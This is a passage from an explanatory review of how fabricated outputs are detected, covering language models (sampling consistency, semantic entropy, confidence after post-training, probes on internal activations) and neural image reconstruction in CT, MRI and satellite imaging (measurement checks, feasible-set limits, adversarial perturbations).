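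### Wrong answers that recur

The *Nature* study covers only confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The study excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions from its training data. Sampling is therefore less useful when more of a model's errors are consistent.

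In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used the same basic method as *HACK*, looking for high-certainty errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They put these questions into two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which includes a few deliberate spelling mistakes, two students prepare for a test. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting fabrications exceeded the certainty threshold. The share varied with the measure of certainty, but high-certainty errors appeared with both semantic entropy and token probability. As in *HACK*, the percentages cover only questions that the model could answer, so they don't show what share of all fabrications sampling would miss.

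Certainty was also higher in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which was trained to follow users' requests. In one comparison, about a fifth of the base model's fabrications had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned model's had a probability of 0.9 or more. A threshold chosen on the base model would therefore have let through many more of the tuned model's errors. Google's larger Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, was at least as certain in its errors as the version with 9 billion.

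### The effect of post-training

In a September 2026 preprint, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues examined this effect of tuning more closely by comparing five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0 and the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if this mean was at least 0.95.

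The base models made 38 to 104 such errors, and the tuned models made 560 to 2,061. Within each pair, the number of errors increased 10 to 35 times. The errors were most common on lesser-known subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month. Annotators checked 500 of the errors and found that 493 were clear factual errors, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

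High-confidence errors were still a minority of all errors in the tuned models, between about 5% and 16%. The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong matters more in practice. For Mistral-7B, about 4% of answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above were wrong before tuning, and about 25% were wrong after it, on the same questions. Someone who kept the old threshold after switching to the tuned version would accept far more fabrications.

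The size of the effect is uncertain because two tables in the preprint give different counts for the same models on the same number of questions.

| Model | Source of the counts | Errors, base | Errors, tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | Main comparison | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times |
| Mistral-7B | Test of prompt formats | 63 | 1,630 | 25.9 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Main comparison | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times |
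| Qwen3-8B | Test of prompt formats | 92 | 924 | 10.0 times |

Qwen3-8B has the largest increase in high-confidence errors in the main comparison but the smallest in the other table. The accuracy results also conflict, since tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in a breakdown by question set. All the tables show that high-confidence errors became much more common, so the increase itself is more credible than any particular estimate of its size.

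The chat format in which tuned models normally receive questions might itself make their answers more certain, which would explain some of the increase. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the number of errors fell but was still 4 to 14 times the base model's. They also tested a Llama model whose developers had released a version from every training stage. It made 63 high-confidence errors before post-training, 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on human preferences and 852 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

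They attribute part of this to preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The usual method rewards making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, however large the gap already is. Training can therefore keep widening the gap even on questions whose answers the model never learned. Capping the gap reduced one Mistral model's high-confidence errors from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight passes through the training data. After one pass, it reduced them only from 1,630 to 1,591, so the missing cap cannot explain most of the errors the tuned model originally made.

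Detection by sampling depends mainly on whether these errors recur. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers per question at temperature 0.7, and 68.4% of the errors persisted. At temperature 1, the setting in the *Nature* study, 44.1% persisted for Mistral and 49.5% for Qwen3-8B. Correct answers also vary more at higher temperatures, so lower persistence doesn't necessarily make errors easier to detect. For Mistral, agreement between samples separated right from wrong high-confidence answers with an AUROC of 0.535 at temperature 0.7 and 0.548 at temperature 1.

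The preprint also reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones, barely better than guessing. The lower figure probably does not describe tuned models' answers in general. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used the same tuned version of Mistral-7B and the same two question sets as the preprint, and found 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on PopQA. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, found 0.70 and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 may refer only to high-confidence answers, since it is close to the preprint's results for sample agreement among those answers. If so, semantic entropy still ranks a tuned model's answers moderately well overall but fails on the ones that look most certain.

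Huang and colleagues did not test current large models. Those models have learned more facts and go through different post-training, so their rate of recurring errors could be higher or lower.

### Misleading patterns in the training data

Like post-training, a pattern in the training text can lead a model to the same wrong guess each time. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such patterns deliberately in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with a chosen probability *ρ*, and otherwise the attribute was random. The team trained small language models on texts about some of these people, then asked them about others.

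Several detectors worked well when *ρ* was 0. All of them became much worse as *ρ* rose toward 0.9. These detectors used token probabilities and internal activations, but repeated answers depend on the same probabilities. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models did this less often as *ρ* rose, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

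Suppose 90% of the people in the training text with a certain surname were born in Sofia. Asked where a stranger with that surname was born, the model may answer "Sofia" in nearly every sample. If the strangers users ask about come from a similar population, this guess is right 90% of the time, and sampling cannot identify the other 10%. If users then start asking about people from families who emigrated, perhaps only 20% of those people were born in Sofia. The samples would agree as often as before, but 80% of the answers would be wrong. The question looks the same and the surname is familiar, so little in the input indicates the shift.

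Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using questions from SimpleQA. They could not measure the training patterns directly, so they counted how often the subjects of a question and of the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models repeated the same answer more often across ten runs and rated their own confidence higher. Part of this rise may come from correct answers, if the averages include them, because correct answers also tend to share articles with their questions. The detector results are stronger evidence. On the two smaller models, every detector became less accurate as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than guessing where it was greatest.

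### Using the scores behind the probabilities

When all the samples agree, the entropy is 0, so it cannot rank one answer above another. Ma and colleagues propose a measure called Semantic Energy for these cases. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If the two leading tokens have logits of 12 and 5, the first gets about 0.999 of their combined probability. Logits of 4 and −3 give the same result, although both are much lower.

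Semantic Energy keeps the overall level of the logits. It groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, then averages the negative logits of the tokens in each group. In the example, the first token has an energy of −12 in one case and −4 in the other. The higher value, −4, indicates more uncertainty. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which tended to give lower logits to images unlike their training data.

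Ma and colleagues tested the measure on questions for which every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 on these questions by definition. The error shares below follow from their published precision-recall figures.

| Model | Question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
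| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

Agreement among a model's answers may be weak evidence that they are correct. On Chinese SimpleQA, a user who trusted Qwen3-8B whenever its answers agreed would have been wrong almost half the time. Semantic Energy helps somewhat in these cases, but with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, it would still rate many fabrications as less uncertain than correct answers.

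The level of the logits also may not have a stable meaning, because the usual training loss does not fix it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialize and constrain the network. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore not suit its next version. The method also requires access to logits, which many commercial services do not provide. It would probably miss a falsehood that appears often in the training text, because the model has been trained on the false answer as much as on a true one.

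### Asking a different model

Two models with different training may make different mistakes. For example, the three chatbots each named a different dissertation for Adam Kalai, so comparing any two of their answers would have revealed a problem. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also found that Mistral, Llama and Gemma made different errors on facts that all three could recall.

The benefit of asking a second model depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose each model answers 20 of 100 questions wrongly. They give the same wrong answer to 8 questions, and each gets 12 others wrong that the other model answers correctly. The models then disagree on 24 questions and agree on 76, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate among the agreed answers is about 11%, compared with 20% for either model alone, but the agreement may make users more confident in the remaining errors. If a user questions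 the first model's answer whenever the second disagrees, that answer will be correct in 12 of the 24 cases.

Two models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same web pages or from text with the same patterns. Wang and colleagues found that all the models they tested became more consistent as the link between the question and the answer grew stronger, so the surname example would probably pass a comparison between two models. Two products can also run on the same underlying model, and comparing them then adds little.

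A second model's token probabilities are also an imperfect substitute for the first model's. When Manakul and colleagues used probabilities from Meta's LLaMA to detect errors in GPT-3's text, the results were noticeably worse than with GPT-3's own probabilities.

### Rephrasing the question

Repeating a question with the same wording tests only the effect of random sampling. Some errors depend on the wording, so rephrasing the question may reveal them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this as an extension of semantic entropy. It should work well on the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, because these are by definition errors on questions that the models answered correctly when asked more directly.

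The two settings in that study also give an idea of how often a question still produces a high-certainty error after the wording changes. For each model, the team took the questions that produced such errors in the child's version and those that did so in the students' version, then divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, this overlap was 27.4% when certainty was measured by probability, compared with 3.6% for random groups of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, it was 16.7%, compared with 2.7%.

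If the two groups are equally large, an overlap of 27.4% means that about 43% of the high-certainty errors in one setting were also high-certainty errors in the other. For semantic entropy, the share is about 29%. The model answered the remaining questions, more than half, either correctly or with less certainty in the other setting. The overlap counts questions rather than answers, so the model may have given different wrong answers to some of the shared questions, which comparing the answers would catch.

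Rephrasing the question would still miss an error tied to its subject. Every version of the question about where the stranger was born contains the surname, which suggests Sofia. Rephrasing can also cause false alarms, because the same experiments show that an ordinary change of setting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Stated confidence

Users can also look for doubt in the answer's wording, or ask the model how sure it is. To test how well the wording reflects the variation between samples, Ji and colleagues had a language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed, then compared the ratings with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.59, depending on the questions. It was lowest for Llama on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, so the wording was least informative on questions where users might especially need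 a sign of doubt.

The two measures can also complement each other because they are only weakly correlated. Ji and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both and tested it with three models and three question sets. It had a higher AUROC than either measure alone in eight of the nine cases. The gain was sometimes tiny. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.792 with semantic entropy to 0.797, while for Mistral on PopQA it rose from 0.66 to 0.74. But the classifier needs labeled examples, so it may have to be retrained when the questions or the model change, a problem that semantic entropy alone was meant to avoid. The computation needed for sampling is easier to reduce, since a probe can estimate semantic entropy without generating extra answers.

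Telling a model to express more doubt can also suppress correct answers. In one test by Huang and colleagues, an instruction to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed only 5.6% of the high-confidence errors and kept just 65.2% of the correct answers. Self-ratings can fail for the same reason as repeated answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, models were more confident in their answers when the question and answer were more strongly associated. A false answer that follows a familiar pattern can therefore recur in every sample, in assertive wording and with a high self-rating.

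## Checking images against their measurements

A language model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, and so can several reconstructions of one scan. But a hospital can also compare a reconstructed image with the scanner's measurements of that patient, which requires no reference image. The check uses the forward model to predict the measurements that the image would produce, and rejects the image if they differ from the real ones by more than would be expected from noise.

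The two-pixel sensor used earlier to explain null-space maps can show how this check misses an error. The sensor records only the sum of the two pixels, and the reading is 4. Suppose real objects come in just two kinds, (3, 1) and (1, 3). A network trained only on (3, 1) returns (3, 1) for this reading. Ten such networks would all return the same image, and its sum would match the reading. If the object is (1, 3), all ten are wrong in both pixels, and the distance between their image and the true one is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

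| Restored image | Predicted reading | Error if the object is (3, 1) | Error if the object is (1, 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2.83 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 3.16 | 1.41 |

The average, (2, 2), halves the worst-case error, but no real object looks like it. In a scan, the average of an image with a lesion and one without might show a faint smudge. The last row shows that the size of the mismatch is a poor guide to the size of the error. If the object is (1, 3), the check rejects (2, 4) and accepts (3, 1), which is twice as far from the truth.

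For this reason, *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reports the mismatch only as context and uses human comparisons of the restored images with the true ones. Trained detectors have the same difficulty. The one from *HalluGen* did much worse on planted fabrications that agreed with the measurements than on those that contradicted them.

### How much mismatch to allow

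If the limit on the mismatch is too low, noise alone will trigger alarms, and if it is too high, fabrications will pass. CT makes the limit easier to set because the detector counts X-ray photons, and these counts vary around their expected values in a known way. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, use this to turn the check into a statistical test. They score a candidate image *x* by how improbable it makes the counts *y*ₛ recorded at each angle *s*:

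*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₛ | *x*)

The test rejects the image if *L*(*x*) is greater than *β* + log(1/*δ*), where *δ* is the accepted risk of rejecting the true image, such as 5%. The threshold *β* comes from the scan itself. At each new angle, the network's reconstruction from the earlier angles predicts the next counts, and *β* adds up the scores of these predictions:

*β* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₛ | *x̂*ₛ₋₁)

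With *δ* at 5%, the true image has at least a 95% chance of passing at every stage of the scan. This guarantee requires a correct model of the scanner and its noise, but it holds even for patients unlike those in the training data.

A shift can still make the test less sensitive. If the network reconstructs unfamiliar anatomy badly, it will also predict the next counts badly, which raises *β* and lets more wrong images pass. Gätzner and Kirschner did not measure this effect, but their comparison of reconstruction methods suggests how large it could be. To be rejected, a wrong image must score higher than the true image by about the gap between *β* and the true image's score. For X-ray images of a computer chip at the highest dose, this gap was about 44,000 with a diffusion model and 1.6 million with filtered backprojection, a standard method that does not learn from data.

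The diffusion-based test usually rejected the true chip image after a rotation of only one degree at high dose, while the test based on filtered backprojection could not reliably reject rotations of more than four degrees. But a small false lesion changes far fewer counts than a rotation, which moves every edge in the image. Gätzner and Kirschner also applied the test to samples from the diffusion model and called every rejected sample a hallucination. This definition excludes any fabrication compatible with the counts. The accepted samples had clearly higher PSNR, but PSNR barely changes when a small structure is wrong.

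### How large a hidden fabrication can be

Passing the test leaves open how far an image can be from the truth. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* gives limits based on the feasible set. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two images in the set, 2.83 in the example. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter for any possible measurement:

kernel size = max ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where *x* and *x*′ are realistic images that could give the same measurement. If the sensor might also meet the objects (5, 1) and (1, 5), a reading of 6 would have a feasible set with a diameter of 5.66. The kernel size would then be 5.66, although the diameter for a reading of 4 would still be 2.83.

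The diameter of a feasible set, *D*, is the distance between its two most distant images, and it sets a minimum for the worst error. For any image *z* that a network returns, the distances from *z* to these two images must add up to at least *D*, so at least one of them is *D*/2 or more. If the object is the farther image, the error is therefore at least *D*/2. More training cannot prevent this, because both objects produce the same measurement.

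The main theorem extends this argument to networks that return several images for one scan. Suppose all the images are realistic and fit the measurement, and no two differ by more than *η*, where *η* is less than half the diameter. Then the network hallucinates a detail of size *η* for at least one object. By the paper's definition, this means that every returned image lies within *η* of a realistic but false image, while at least one lies *η* or more from the true image. The "detail" can also be the absence of a real structure.

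The network that always returns (3, 1) meets these conditions because its outputs never vary. A network that returns (3, 1) in some samples and (1, 3) in others does not meet them, because its outputs are 2.83 apart. Its user would see both candidates and know that the measurement did not determine which was correct. The theorem also covers networks whose output barely changes when noise changes the measurement, so stability, though usually desirable, doesn't protect against hallucination.

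The kernel size also limits how large a detail a network can invent, provided its images are realistic and fit the measurement. Such images belong to the same feasible set as the true image, so their distance from it cannot exceed that set's diameter.

These limits depend on strong assumptions. The noise must be added to the measurement and have a fixed maximum, but mathematical models of scanner noise usually have no maximum, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The network's images must also belong to a set of realistic images defined in advance. This set excludes blurred averages such as (2, 2) and impossible anatomy, but no general method can guarantee that an output is realistic. Finally, the distance must reflect differences that matter to the user, so the team calculates errors by region.

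A test on handwritten digits shows how noise creates ambiguity. The team trained the same network to sharpen low-resolution digits without noise and at two noise levels, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same low-resolution version, so the kernel size without noise was zero. The noise-free network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. With more noise, the kernel size grew and the networks hallucinated more often. The counts come from visual inspection of small, simple images, but they suggest that unfamiliar inputs do less harm when the measurements nearly determine the image.

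### Estimating the diameter from sample images

Nobody has a complete list of realistic brain scans, so the team estimates the diameter from a sample.

1. Run every sample image through the forward model to predict its measurement.
2. For the scan in question, keep the images whose predicted measurement differs from the actual one by no more than the noise.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of these images.
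4. Take the largest distance as the estimated diameter.

For that scan, any network's worst error is at least half of this estimate. A radiologist can also look at the two images that differ most to see what the scan does not determine.

If all the sample images are realistic, the estimate can be too low but never too high, because adding images can only increase the largest distance. It approaches the true diameter as the sample grows, but only if sampling can reach every part of the set of realistic images. A distribution shift breaks this condition. A thousand copies of (3, 1) give an estimate of 0, as if the reading left no doubt about the image, but adding a single (1, 3) would raise it to 2.83. A sample of adult brains may likewise give a small estimate for a child's scan because it lacks the children's brains that would also fit. A small estimate is therefore weak reassurance after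 a shift, although a large one is still a valid warning.

If no sample image fits the scan, the method gives no result, which at least alerts the user. But if exactly one fits, the estimated diameter is 0, and the user could conclude that the scan is unambiguous when there was too little data to tell.

### Tests on MRI scans and satellite images

For MRI, the team simulated eightfold-accelerated scans of more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection. They found no usable pairs. Even for the most similar measurements, a U-Net's reconstructions showed details that distinguished the two brains, so the differences between the measurements were more than noise. The scans could still be ambiguous, because brains vary in so many ways that even a large collection may not contain two with indistinguishable measurements.

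The team therefore made pairs artificially. It copied a detail from one scan, removed the part the scanner would have recorded, and pasted the rest into another scan, blending the edges. If the result looks realistic, no one can tell from the measurements whether the patient has that detail.

Added and removed blood vessels, a replaced ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and a cyst of the pineal gland all looked realistic after this treatment. The U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes, so it would have missed the cyst in a patient who really had it. By contrast, removing the measured part of a mass greatly changed its appearance, so a network that fits the measurements could not have invented the original mass. It was unclear whether the altered mass still looked realistic. If it did, the network could have missed the altered mass.

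A radiologist could use the same procedure to check a suspicious structure by trying to replace it with normal tissue. However, the procedure requires a known, linear forward model and a person to judge what looks realistic. It also tests only the details someone thinks to check, which makes it less useful for a disease the hospital has not seen.

To compare errors with the theoretical limits, the team swapped ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs after filtering out unsuitable cases. The larger of the U-Net's two errors was usually well above half the distance between the paired images, but of the same order of magnitude. Geometry guarantees that the larger error is at least half that distance, so the experiment can show how close real errors come to the limit but cannot test the limit itself. Some errors exceeded the whole distance. With the complete feasible set, this could not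 happen for a realistic output that fits the measurement, but two images are a very incomplete sample of that set.

The search worked better on Sentinel-2 satellite images, which a diffusion model sharpened from 10 meters per pixel to 2.5. The team had only 179 pairs of high- and low-resolution images, too few to expect two whole images to match, so it cut them into more than 160,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. This gave enough matches at low resolution. The model's worst errors were close to half the estimated diameter. This suggests that its output lay near the middle of the feasible set, like (2, 2) in the example, and that it avoided larger errors by producing less sharp images.

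Small patches make matches easier to find but can exaggerate the ambiguity, because they leave out the surroundings. For a patch in the middle of a forest, the method may suggest farmland, which is possible but unlikely. The pasting procedure gave clearer results for particular details. The low-resolution image could not show whether certain buildings were in good condition. But an attempt to erase a group of houses only blurred them, so a model that fits the measurements can be trusted to show some structure there.

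### Reconstructing the same scan several times

Comparing several images reconstructed from the same scan can reveal uncertainty that a single image hides. Developers can produce these images by training an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting values, or by drawing several samples from a diffusion model. They treat areas where the images differ as uncertain. But Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, warn that the members of an ensemble share their training data and can therefore fail together on unfamiliar images. The ten networks trained only on (3, 1) are an extreme case of this shared failure.

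Diffusion samples should vary by a particular amount, which Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, try to measure. They split an image into a part *a* that affects the measurement *y* and a part *b* that does not. For the two-pixel sensor, *a* is the sum of the pixels and *b* their difference. The variance of *b* is then

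Var(*b* | *y*) = E[Var(*b* | *a*)] + Var(E[*b* | *a*])

The first term is the ambiguity that would remain even if *a* were known exactly. The second comes from uncertainty about *a*, which better measurements or a better network can reduce. If half of all objects are (3, 1) and half are (1, 3), the difference is 2 or −2 with equal probability, and its variance is 4. If a network always returns (3, 1), the variance of the difference in its output is 0, so the network appears far more certain than the measurement justifies.

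Guo and colleagues test whether samples vary enough by drawing many for each test image and ranking the true image among them, for example by the overall size of *b*. If the samples have the right spread, the true image is equally likely to take any rank. If its rank is at the extremes too often, the samples vary too little. In a simulation with a known answer, the variance of their model's samples averaged 98.5% of the correct value. They also applied the test to brain activity reconstructed from scalp electrodes, and report that it revealed problems that did not show up in measures of image quality. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the test examines only a few summary quantities.

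The result also applies only to the population the test images came from. Suppose 99% of the training objects were (3, 1). A perfectly calibrated model would return (1, 3) in 1% of its samples, so five samples would all show (3, 1) about 95% of the time. If the sensor moves to a place where half the objects are (1, 3), the reading is still 4, so the model still returns (1, 3) in only 1% of its samples. All five samples then agree on the wrong image in about 48% of cases.

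### Using different parts of the measurements

Kim and Fridovich-Keil vary the measurements instead of the network. A CT scanner takes X-ray views from many angles, so software can reconstruct the patient several times, each from a different random subset of the views. If the patient resembles the training data, the network should fill the gaps correctly, and the images should agree. Otherwise, the network may introduce different errors into each image.

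They tested this with simulated CT scans of handwritten digits, using a network trained only on the digit 0. For each of the ten digits, they scanned ten images ten times from different random angles. The reconstructions of 0 varied less from scan to scan than those of the other digits, which also had larger errors. The difference was clearest with 11 views. Each view had 22 readings, so the network had to reconstruct 784 pixels from 242 readings.

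The experiment is a small first test, as Kim and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge. They trained the network on only one digit, so part of the difference may be because a 0 is easier to reconstruct consistently. Training a second network on another digit would show whether the low variation follows the training data. They also simulated ten new scans of each image, whereas a hospital would have to divide a single scan. A scan with 33 views can be divided into only three separate subsets of 11, and three images give only a rough estimate of variation.

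A network's reconstructions of the same scan can agree too closely with one another even without distribution shift. Gätzner and Kirschner resampled the views of each scan 1,000 times, reconstructed an image from each resample with a U-Net, and calculated a range for every pixel. The ranges often missed the true value, especially at low doses, even on held-out images from the same collections as the training data.

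Kim and Fridovich-Keil describe two ways their method could fail. A familiar object could cause a false alarm if its scan is noisier than the training images. The method also cannot detect the unfamiliar part of an object if that part does not affect the measurements. For example, the two-pixel sensor gives a reading of 4 for (1, 3) however often it repeats the scan.

A later method from the same laboratory does not compare finished images. Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *KLIP*, use the corrections that bring a diffusion model's image closer to the measurements after each denoising step. An unfamiliar structure should need larger corrections, because nothing like it was in the training data. KLIP adds them up for each block of the image:

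KLIP = ½ ∫ E‖*g*(*t*) *s*(*xₜ*, *y*; *t*)‖² d*t*

Here *s* is the correction within the block at time *t*, *g* is a weight that depends on the step, and E is the average over several samples. For example, if the training values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the score is *y*²/8 plus a constant. A reading of 1 adds 0.125 and a reading of 4 adds 2, so the score rises quickly as readings become unusual.

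Kheirandish and colleagues trained diffusion models on CT scans of healthy livers and added realistic synthetic tumors to 100 test scans, which they reconstructed from 24 views. They report that KLIP can detect and locate the tumors. Dividing the image into blocks was essential. In a preliminary test with small star-shaped marks, the total for the whole image did not separate marked scans from normal ones, while the totals for single blocks separated them much better.

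In principle, KLIP needs no unfamiliar examples, but the team tuned its settings on some of the test tasks and reused them on the others, so they may not suit a new scanner or organ. An alarm shows only that the patient is unusual, and the network may still have reconstructed the tumor correctly. KLIP also cannot detect a structure that leaves the measurements unchanged, because the model then has nothing to correct.

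### False structures from tiny changes

Networks can also fail when the measurements of two objects differ very slightly. Suppose the second object is (1, 3.01), which gives a reading of 4.01. A network trained without noise can learn to correctly return (3, 1) for 4 and (1, 3.01) for 4.01. But noise of 0.01 in the reading is then enough to make it return the wrong object.

*The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If a network accurately recovers two images whose difference the scanner barely registers, the network must be unstable, and some inputs will make it add false structures or remove real ones. Making the network more stable does not solve the problem, because it will then return nearly the same image in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

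Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for such inputs in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. For each fastMRI scan, they made a target image by drawing a short white line on the network's normal reconstruction. They then adjusted the raw measurements in 150 small steps so that the network would produce the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They allowed no measured value to change by more than 0.000001 in the data's units.

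The table compares original and altered scans, and all figures are averages. The input columns use a plain reconstruction without a neural network. "Single-coil" and "multi-coil" refer to the number of receivers that record the signal. VarNet is a neural network that uses the forward model during reconstruction.

| Network and scans | PSNR of inputs (dB) | PSNR of network outputs (dB) | SSIM of network outputs |
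|---|---:|---:|---:|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

The inputs were almost identical, with an average SSIM of 1.00 in every row, but the networks' outputs differed noticeably. The damage often spread well beyond the line. Some knee joints changed shape, and some brain images gained what looked like extra folds.

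Buğday and colleagues then tried to detect the altered scans without a reference. They compared each network's image with one from total variation, a classical method that favors smooth areas with clean edges, assuming that the classical method would not invent the structure. PSNR, SSIM and a measure of average error all failed because the scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely. The classical and neural images probably differ so much overall that one more false structure barely changes the scores.

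They did not report running the altered images back through the forward model. A white line normally changes some of the patterns the scanner records, but the recorded values had barely changed, so this check might have worked better in some cases. It would fail if the network had placed the false structure in patterns the scanner does not measure.

It is also uncertain how often such failures happen by chance. Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause them, but they optimized every change they tested to make the network fail, and random noise is much less likely to form such a pattern. The theory they cite shows only that the probability is above zero, so failures could affect one scan in a hundred or one in a billion. Earlier studies also disagree about whether neural networks are more sensitive to small changes than classical methods.

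Further measurements can settle some of these cases by shrinking the feasible set. If the two-pixel sensor also recorded the left pixel, a value of 1 would rule out (3, 1). *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* quotes a clinical study in which Hakim and colleagues used further measurements to evaluate commercial software for faster MRI. They found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, although overall image quality was mostly as good as before or better. In two patients, the software produced marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D scans, showed no lesions there.

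## Reading fabrication from the model's internal states

A language model's answer can't be checked against scanner measurements, but whoever runs the model can record the numbers it computes while producing the answer. These may show uncertainty that isn't apparent from the wording. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, each list has 3,584 numbers. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

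A probe takes the model's internal activations and estimates the chance that its answer is wrong. Probes often do well on questions like those in their training data, but researchers disagree about how well they work on other questions.

### How a linear probe works

Building a linear probe, the simplest kind, takes five steps.

1. Put a large set of questions with known answers to the model and keep its responses.
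2. Label each response as right or wrong, usually by having another language model compare it with the known answer.
3. Record the activations of one layer at one token, often the last token of the response.
4. Find a weight for every activation, so that wrong responses get high totals and right ones get low totals.
5. Use the same weights to score new responses.

For step 4, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use logistic regression, which is the usual choice. Let *hᵢ* be the activations for response *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the response is wrong and −1 if it is right. (The paper uses the opposite signs, which makes no practical difference.) The method chooses the weights *θ* and a constant *b* that minimize

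(1/*N*) Σ log(1 + e^(−*yᵢ*(*θ*·*hᵢ* + *b*))) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when responses get totals on the wrong side of zero. The second keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit accidents in the training examples. For a new response with activations *h*, the estimated chance of an error is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*·*h* + *b*)))

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. A response with activations (2, 1) has a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so *p* is 0.73. A response with activations (1, 2) has a total of −1.5, so *p* is 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations, which researchers call a "truth direction", and the total measures how far a response lies along it.

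Probes are attractive partly because they need little extra computation. Semantic entropy requires about ten sampled answers, while a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *DRIFT* that their detector adds less than 0.1% to the computation for one token. The detector can also score a question before the model has answered, so a system could send risky questions to a stronger model without delay. On Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 when it also used the answer, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy.

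Probes might also detect errors that aren't apparent from the output. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare a language model to a student who senses that an answer is a guess but would never write that on the exam. In their tests on Qwen, detection was best around layer 20 of 28 and declined in later layers. They suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because the model does not need it to choose the next word. This is plausible, but the decline alone doesn't show what information was discarded.

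### The shortcut in RAGTruth

A probe can also score well by detecting something that only correlates with fabrication. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in RAGTruth. Models fabricate far more often in its restaurant descriptions than in its other two tasks, so a probe can score well by recognizing the task.

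A rule that ignores the answer and flags every description measures how much recognizing the task helps. On answers from Llama-2 7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading method, ReDeEP, estimates how strongly the model attends to the supplied document and how much it adds from memory. Its AUROC was 0.73, or 0.75 in a second version.

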